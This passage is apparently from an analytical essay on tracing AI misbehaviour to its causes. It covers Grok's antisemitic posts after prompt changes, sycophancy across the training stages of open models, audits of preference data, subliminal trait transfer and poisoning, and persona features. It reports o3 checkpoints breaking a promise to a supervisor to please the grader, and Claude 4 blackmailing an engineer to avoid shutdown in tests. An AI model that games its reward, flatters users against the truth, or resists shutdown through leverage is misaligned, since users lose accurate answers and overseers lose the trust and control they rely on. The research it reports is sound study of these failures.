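The timing also suggests that xAI's explanation is incomplete. The Forward, a Jewish news outlet, reports that Grok was blaming "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity" in Hollywood on July 6, a day before the faulty update. According to PolitiFact, xAI had changed Grok's published prompt over that holiday weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, adds that such claims were supposed to be substantiated. xAI removed the politically incorrect line and took the bot offline on the same day,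 July 8, so the end of the outbreak doesn't show which change had mattered. On July 15, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and accounts of Grok's troubles that summer mention no second outbreak, which is some evidence that the published line was not enough by itself to cause the first.

Musk offered another explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09%, as toxic. The researchers read these and found that most followed requests to play a character or copied the tone of hostile users. That fits both Musk's explanation and xAI's complaint about the instruction telling Grok to copy users' tone. However, the software found no identity attacks in a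 period that includes July 8, so the collection probably missed the worst posts. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have deleted serious failures before the researchers could collect them.

Ablations also need well-chosen prompts because the rate is so low. Even with every instruction in place, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one toxic reply on average, and roughly four in ten such samples would contain none. Testers therefore have to use threads known to produce toxic replies, and the effect they measure applies to those threads rather than to ordinary use.

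If xAI's account is right, someone at the company deliberately wrote an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people, the instruction later came back into use by accident, and probably nobody wanted Grok to praise Hitler. An ablation can identify the instruction as a cause of that praise, but only xAI's records can show who wrote it and what they expected it to do.

Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the outbreak, had a different problem that didn't come from any such line. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model often consulted Musk's opinions on sensitive subjects although its official instructions didn't tell it to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Deleting instructions one by one would not have found the cause.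 xAI added instructions to discourage the searches and said it was also working on a fix to the model itself. The added instructions may well have worked, but that wouldn't mean the prompt had caused the problem.

### The New York Times test

In September 2025, the New York Times published a broader test of Grok's instructions, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and repeated them under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

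According to the Times's results in FlowingData (2025), by July 11 Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without the public prompt, which amounts to an ablation of the whole prompt. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

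This design rules out the user mix as the cause, because the questions stayed the same while the prompts changed. xAI wrote the prompts, so any difference they made came from its choices. WUSF (2025), a public radio station, recounts that Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilization was once misinformation and disinformation. After Musk promised to "fix that by morning", the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favorite subject of his. The test and the public promises are good evidence that xAI intended some of the rightward shift. They aren't evidence that it intended the leftward shift on social issues, which was more likely a side effect.

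The evidence for an overall shift is weaker than the headline figures suggest. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, 35 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The separation between economic and social questions, and the thousands of answers the Times examined, make pure chance less likely. Scores on political questionnaires are also easily affected by how the questions are asked. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that academic audits found answers depend more on the prompt than on the model, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites work in which changing only the asker's stated identity shifted scores. The comparison between Grok's prompts is fair because the questions were identical throughout, but other questions might produce a larger or smaller shift.

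It is also unclear how closely the test matched what people saw on X. Grok 4 arrived in the middle of the period, and an old prompt may affect a newer model differently. Running every prompt on one later model shows how the prompts change that model's answers, but not what the May version of Grok told users. If the API used different models for different dates, the test would mix changes in the model with changes in the prompt. The public bot also read posts and search results that a bare survey question doesn't include. The instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts came from a separate piece of software, so a test that used only the published prompts would have left them out.

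### Removing features inside the model

Researchers can also ablate, or switch off, parts of the network itself. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can change while the model is writing. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) switched off 20 units, which it called sycophancy neurons, in a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. Before the change, the model told a user who doubted its correct answer, "You are absolutely right to question that." Afterwards, it kept to its answer.

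More often, researchers look for a direction, a combination of activations that corresponds to a trait. They then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, which should strengthen the behavior, or subtracting it, which should weaken the behavior. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors gave a simple recipe for finding such directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts it. One prompt tells the model to show a trait such as sycophancy, and another tells it to show the opposite. A judge model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining trait replies minus the average over the remaining opposite ones.

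Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started from a bad behavior instead. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, the effect that CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek's model. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after the bad training, steered the model with each, and found the ten that most strongly controlled the behavior.

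The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it suppressed them in the badly trained versions. Together these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because the first shows that the feature can produce the behavior and the second shows that the trained models depend on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters in pre-training, and that training on bad advice then amplified them. They call their case relatively easy, since they already knew what misbehavior to look for and were comparing a model before and after a short, narrow course of training.

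Redundancy also complicates interventions on internal features. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found several independent directions that all tracked the same preferences, and steering that worked on one model failed on a larger one. An intervention can also succeed without acting on the original cause. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers reduced sycophancy in two models by steering them toward roles such as a skeptic, using directions that other researchers had extracted for a different purpose. The models may still have learned to be sycophantic for reasons unrelated to skepticism.

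Even a correct account of the mechanism doesn't show who or what put it there. Wang and colleagues knew where the bad advice came from because they had generated it. They list three ways the same thing could happen in practice: a developer fails to clean its data, an attacker poisons the data, or a model learns to cheat on tasks that graders can't check properly. The active features may give some clue to the kind of data involved. For example, obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for satire, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. But a careless developer and a saboteur could use the same examples, and the activations wouldn't distinguish their motives.

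Persona vectors can also form long before the training that people blame. Moskvoretskii and colleagues searched 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3 for vectors for four traits, including sycophancy. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, before anyone had shown the model an example conversation or rated one of its answers. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Finding a sycophancy vector in a company's chatbot is therefore no evidence that the company trained it to flatter.

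## Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of training

A tendency that appears early in pre-training can still grow a great deal later. Researchers find out when it grows by giving the same test to the checkpoint from each stage and comparing the scores. If a model flatters users in 20% of its replies after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and in 35% after preference training, something in preference training added 15 percentage points. The scores alone don't reveal the cause, since the data, the training method and the amount of training usually all change between stages.

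The measured effect of a stage also depends on which stages came before it. If SFT has already raised the flattery rate to 90%, preference training can add at most 10 points, even if it could have taught the base model to flatter just as well. SFT caused the flattery in this case, but skipping it might not have prevented any. Measuring the effect of preference training alone would require a second training run without SFT.

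### The view that human preferences are to blame

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like to hear agreement, so models trained on their ratings learn to agree. Much of the evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

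"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings rewarded sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had marked the better answer. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the workers' choices from these labels. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The researchers also optimized answers to score higher on the preference model used to train Claude 2, a network trained to predict such choices, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

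Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgments were "likely" responsible "in part" for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues say many later papers repeated this without testing it against earlier stages of training. Raters seem to favor sycophantic answers slightly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. But a model could have become sycophantic before anyone rated its answers.

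### Three open models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, small models whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage along with most of the training data. They used three tests:

- **Rebuttals.** The model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and a user argues for a different answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
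- **Opinions.** A user describes their background and views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks where the model stands. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **Social.** The model responds to requests for advice, Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and statements that rest on doubtful assumptions. Another model judges whether it comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

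| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
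| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, three of them in OLMo 3. The average increase in those four was 4.2 points. Every SFT checkpoint had at least 92% of the later score. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

The 92% figure overstates the importance of the early stages on the opinion test, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. Measured from this neutral score, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points higher after SFT and 42.0 points higher after preference training, so the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later level. The base model was already 22.1 points above neutral. SFT added 12.7 points and preference training added 7.2.

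OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 21.9 points between the base model and the final release. Supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points, preference training added 2.2, and the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added 11.7. This last stage scores answers by checks such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is right. It isn't obvious why this should teach a model to agree about politics, and a similar stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues couldn't examine the answers behind OLMo 3's rise in the last stage because the developers had released only the prompts and rewards for it.

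The averages also omit some large changes because the social score excludes two of the measures on Reddit posts. Preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 avoided direct guidance on these posts by 18.1 points, but lowered the rate at which it accepted the writer's framing by 17.2 points. In Tülu 3, avoidance rose by 15.7 points and acceptance fell by 1.5. Whether preference training made these models more sycophantic therefore depends partly on which behaviors one counts.

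### Looking for sycophancy in the data of each stage

Yang and colleagues then tried to use the training data to explain the scores. For each finished model, they computed a sycophancy direction, like the persona vectors described earlier, from 450 pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with a user. They ran samples of training data through the model and measured how far the activations pointed in that direction. This gave each dataset a value called a projection.

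SFT data and preference data had similar average projections. The averages were equal in SmolLM3, higher for preference data in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and higher for SFT data in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). But SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that the models' exposure to sycophancy was probably greatest during SFT.

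This evidence is much weaker than the test scores. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems. A typical one, in which a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, contains nothing sycophantic. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring data often contained named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly detect those. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations also barely increased the model's sycophancy, although subtracting it did make the model less sycophantic.

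The number of examples is also a poor guide to their influence. Preference training uses the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and the preferred answers had higher projections in all three families. A fairly small number of such pairs could have a large effect. Yang and colleagues say that the projections don't establish causes.

### Why studies disagree about the stage

Comparisons with base models are the least reliable, because a base model may never answer the question. On the social test, a filter for coherent, relevant replies kept only 15% to 48% of replies from base models, but over 90% from most later checkpoints. OLMo 3's base model comforted users in 26.4% of its advice replies before filtering and 47.1% after, so filtering reduces the measured increase after SFT from 57.5 to 37.0 percentage points. When asked for a one-word verdict on writers whom Reddit had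 faulted, OLMo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of them and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%, because each gave almost the same verdict on every post.

Differences between checkpoints can also come from the prompt format. Later checkpoints received the rebuttal as a chat message, but base models received plain text ending with "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change. This may explain some of the base models' high scores on the rebuttal test. Yao and colleagues guarded against this by running every checkpoint in both formats, and found that the chat format neither created nor removed the sycophancy they measured.

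A model may also keep its answer because it is confident, even if the user influences it strongly. Suppose a base model assigns its own answer 3 times the probability of the user's, and the user's objection multiplies the odds in favor of the user's answer by 4. The model switches. After SFT, it assigns its own answer 50 times the probability of the user's, and the same objection multiplies the odds by 20, so the model keeps its answer. A count of changed answers would show sycophancy falling, even though the objection shifted the odds by a factor five times as large.

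Yao and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints on answers the models held about equally firmly. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, and later training mostly preserved this ranking. Base models rarely gave up a correct answer after a bare "I don't think that's right", but models often did so after SFT. Preference training then made this less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2. Earlier researchers who blamed different training stages had often measured different behaviors.

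The boundaries between stages are also blurred. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on moral questions. They wrote the first verdict for each checkpoint, so that all had the same answer to defend, and compared how each reacted to an opposing opinion and to a neutral remark. In most lineages, the models gave in to users before SFT began. OLMo 3 became much more likely to do so when its developers added instruction-style data late in pre-training. Within 2,000 training steps, the gap between its chance of abandoning the verdict after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark grew from 24 to 59 percentage points. This change did happen in pre-training, but calling it a product of pre-training would be misleading because the developers had chosen text that resembles SFT data.

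For SmolLM3, whether SFT appears to raise or lower the rebuttal score depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. The score after SFT was 12.5 points lower than the base model's, but 28.9 points higher than that of a mid-training checkpoint between the two, which scored 24.5%.

### When preference training does raise sycophancy

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints as Yang and colleagues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after preference training, and the rate stayed stable through the last stage.

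On Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, the same preference training added only 3.3 points. The two results may well be compatible. The rebuttals in that test always proposed a specific answer and often included invented evidence, and the SFT checkpoint already gave in to 60.5% of them. Preference training may have mainly taught OLMo 3 to give in to weaker pressure, which a test with strong arguments would largely miss.

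Blank and colleagues then identified the cause within the preference data. For about half of the pairs, OLMo 3's developers had taken the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a small one, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. The large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%.

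This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of stages, because only the labels changed. It also explains why Tülu 3 behaved differently. Tülu 3's own preference training slightly lowered sycophancy on this test, but when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models' answers the developer uses.

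### From stage to responsibility

Yang and colleagues use these results to shift blame for sycophancy from human preferences to developers' decisions about data. They add that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risks.

The problem with this argument is that developers also control preference training. They choose the prompts, the answers to compare and the judges. In OLMo 3, the judgments came from GPT-4.1 and from the rule favoring the larger Qwen model. Tülu 3's developers also used a GPT model as judge, and SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's preference data. So even if preference training had been the main source of sycophancy in these models, the sycophancy would still have resulted from developers' decisions about data. None of the three models was trained on ratings from its own users, unlike GPT-4o in OpenAI's April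 2025 update.

For the same reason, the study doesn't directly test the claim by Sharma and colleagues, which concerned human judgments. A company that trains on crowd workers' choices could see a much larger effect at the preference stage than these three developers did.

Human preferences may also have affected the SFT data, because other language models wrote a sizable portion of it, and those models had been through preference training. If human raters taught an older model to flatter, and a developer then used its replies as examples, the new model would become sycophantic during SFT even though the habit began with human ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and made a preliminary check by scoring replies that Reddit users had preferred. These had lower projections than both the SFT data and the preference data, but the human writing style alone may have lowered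 the scores. The check also can't show what a commercial model learned from its raters.

Even so, knowing the stage helps developers reduce sycophancy and helps investigators decide which records to request. It is less helpful for judging intent. OLMo 3's developers apparently chose the two Qwen models because they differed in quality, and Blank and colleagues describe the resulting sycophancy as unintended, which would make it a training artifact.

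### Reward-seeking in an OpenAI training run

Comparing checkpoints from one stage avoids some of these problems, because the training method stays the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do whatever earned reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to observe directly because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers.

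The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only with a certain file-editing tool, and the copy had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

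| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes thus made a difference of 16 points early in the run and 78 points late in the run. Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, so the researchers also tested which party the model followed when they conflicted over harmless questions of coding style. The grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The relative influence of those three changed much less, which is hard to explain if the model was only getting better at learning from documents.

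Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied a single run. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. They still show that a training artifact can grow during a stage meant to make a model more capable. In the promise test, the late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader wanted, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

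### When the checkpoints are secret

An OpenAI researcher carried out most of the training for that study, and outsiders could not have repeated it. Companies seldom publish checkpoints from the middle of training. Yao and colleagues compared only the base and finished versions of some open models, such as Qwen2.5 and Mistral. This comparison can show whether the training after pre-training raised sycophancy overall, but not whether SFT or preference training was responsible. Outsiders can't make even this comparison for a closed model without a public base version. They can compare successive releases, but the company may have changed the pre-training data, the later training and the system prompt between them.

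Related open models are a poor substitute for a model's own checkpoints. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a finished model would give in on under pressure. For the smaller version of Tülu 3, its own checkpoint from after preference training removed 85% of the error left after predicting from the model's behavior without pressure. A model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. An outsider who studies OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 has even weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which doesn't share a base with either.

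A company could publish its scores for each stage without releasing any weights, but readers would still need to know exactly how it tested the checkpoints. Two careful groups measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers before and after the same preference training. One found an increase of 3 points, while the other found an increase of 20.

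## Auditing training data and reward signals

If a model becomes more sycophantic between two checkpoints, investigators look at the data the developer used in between. With preference data, an auditor can count the answers that flatter the user or check whether raters chose them over the alternatives, but only the raters' choices show pressure toward flattery. If 30% of both the preferred and the rejected answers flatter the user, the dataset contains plenty of flattery but puts no obvious pressure on a model to flatter more. Counting is more useful for SFT data, which has no rejected answers to compare.

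An auditor can test a reward signal by having it score pairs of answers that differ in how much they flatter the user. Companies rarely let outsiders do this, though OpenAI examined its own reward signals after its April 2025 update. Most public audits therefore use open datasets.

### The margin in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta audited three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, an open platform, people vote between answers, usually from two different models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

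A language model graded each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more agreeable, minus the share in which it is less agreeable. A margin of zero means no overall preference for agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin for inappropriate agreement |
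|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The last column counts only agreement with claims that the answer should have corrected or qualified, and the margins there are much smaller. Raters can produce a large margin in favor of agreement without rewarding sycophancy. Suppose users are right in 800 of 1,000 conversations, and each pair contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. Raters who always choose the accurate answer would produce a margin of +60 points. An auditor can't distinguish them from raters who enjoy flattery without checking whether the user was right.

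Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For correct factual claims, it was +14.5 in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learned to flatter from annotators' general preference for agreement.

Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well than the other two datasets. When its users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the margin was +23.4, higher than for correct factual claims, compared with +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In these conversations, someone wrongly blames a friend or excuses their own conduct, so they matter a great deal for sycophancy. Chatbot Arena's voters also resemble a company's users more closely than paid annotators do. The differences may come partly from whom each project asked and what it told them to judge,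 both of which a developer controls.

Even a preference for justified agreement could have bad effects, because the training pairs record only which answer was preferred, not whether the user was right. A model trained on them may learn that agreement is good in general.

The grading is noisy, but the overall result seems fairly solid. The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 test answers, and in all 24 errors it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the annotators did not. Different graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, counting ties, only 54% to 61% of the time, but the margin was positive in every dataset with each of the three graders.

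### How a small margin can have a large effect

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets, so their margins don't show how sycophantic a model trained on them would become. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how a bias in people's choices enters the learned reward and training then amplifies that bias.

In a simplified example, a model gives a sycophantic answer 20% of the time and an honest one otherwise. Raters who see both choose the sycophantic answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, the sycophantic answer's reward is higher than the honest answer's by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by e^(0.2β), where β measures how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. The sycophancy rate rises from 20% to 23% with β = 1, and to 65% with β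 = 10.

If the raters had preferred the honest answer by the same margin, β = 10 would have lowered the rate to about 3%. Whether the rate rises or falls therefore depends on the bias in the comparisons, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. The size of the change also depends on β, which an auditor can't learn from the dataset.

### Rubrics with good intentions

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to score answers against a written rubric. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric about an admirable value could teach sycophancy, and deliberately looked for values likely to do so. For each of 200 candidate values, a language model predicted whether a judge who cared strongly about that value would prefer the sycophantic or the appropriate answer in 20 scenarios. The researchers kept 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and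 social harmony, for which the model predicted the sycophantic answer in at least 17 scenarios.

They then asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired rubric that rewarded its opposite.

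The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations on average, compared with 36.93% for the suppressing rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%, so emphasizing the values added about 2 points and suppressing them removed about 1. The gap between the paired rubrics was 1.66 points halfway through training and might have kept growing with more steps.

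This effect is small given how consistently the rubrics' values seemed to favor sycophancy. This may be because the researchers' scenarios offered a clear choice, while a small model's own answers may differ little in how sycophantic they are, which would leave the judge little difference to reward.

The experiment shows how a training artifact can come from good intentions. A manager might ask for a more supportive assistant, have a language model write the rubric, and end up with a more sycophantic model that nobody wanted. But the rubric would be evidence of the developer's state of mind. Someone who approved the sentence about avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong" could hardly claim to be surprised by the result, while someone who never read the rubric might only have been careless.

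How often this happens in practice is unknown. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing them sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it. The effect might also be weaker in a larger model, or under the limits companies usually place on how far training can change a model.

### Data that would pass an audit

An audit can also miss real pressure. The preference data that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic looked harmless when Blank and colleagues examined it. A language model scored how far each answer endorsed the user's stance, from 0 to 1, and the preferred answers scored 0.010 lower on average than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. An auditor would probably have predicted from these figures that the data would make a model less sycophantic.

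Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme example, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before, even though someone reading its training data would find no mention of them.

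Training data other than number lists can also pass on a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's favorite animal from its faithful paraphrases, even when the paraphrased text contradicted that preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work in which researchers selected preference pairs that seemed unrelated to a trait, then produced the trait in several different models by training on them.

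Judge models can transmit traits too. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write number lists and a judge with a favorite animal choose between them. Training the student on those choices moved it toward that animal, though results were uneven. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used only a judge's scores for made-up syllables or numbers. They established a small effect in 17 of 48 set-ups, typically a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

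Researchers disagree about how much these findings matter outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in open models disappeared when they trained all the weights, and appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model named wolves 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but only 13% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. However, Cloud and colleagues got reliable effects in OpenAI's models through a service that doesn't disclose its training method. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites researchers who also saw the effect only with LoRA-style training but took this as a clue to how it works. It also cites others who found that ordinary prose can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

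Hidden transfer is therefore a poor default explanation for a commercial chatbot's flattery. It is more plausible when a company trains a model on the answers or scores of a closely related one. An auditor can check for this by testing the models that produced the data as well as reading the data. That would have worked for OLMo 3. When Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

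### Text about misbehaving AI

Pre-training data is another concern for auditors because it contains much science fiction, journalism and research about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model trained to predict this text might learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do so itself.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pre-training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one harmful, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. For some scenarios, they had generated thousands of documents showing an AI in a similar situation and added them to the training data of two of the models. They wrote none for the other scenarios.

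| Text about AI in pre-training | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad examples hurt. Text about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices even on questions without matching documents, while text about misbehaving AI made no difference on those questions. The rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would score 50%. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices, but the filter removed about 9% of the pre-training data, including neutral discussion, so the model may simply have known less about why the harmful option was tempting.

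All four models then went through the same SFT and preference training. When the system prompt called for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure makes bad behavior easier to train away. Counting stories about evil AI in a dataset would therefore be a poor way to predict the finished model's behavior. These were single training runs of small models, tested on multiple-choice questions.

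In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered whether training had rewarded such behavior, directly or by accident, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with almost no tasks where the model acted on its own using tools. In the unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how AI characters behave. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was aimed at the blackmail test.

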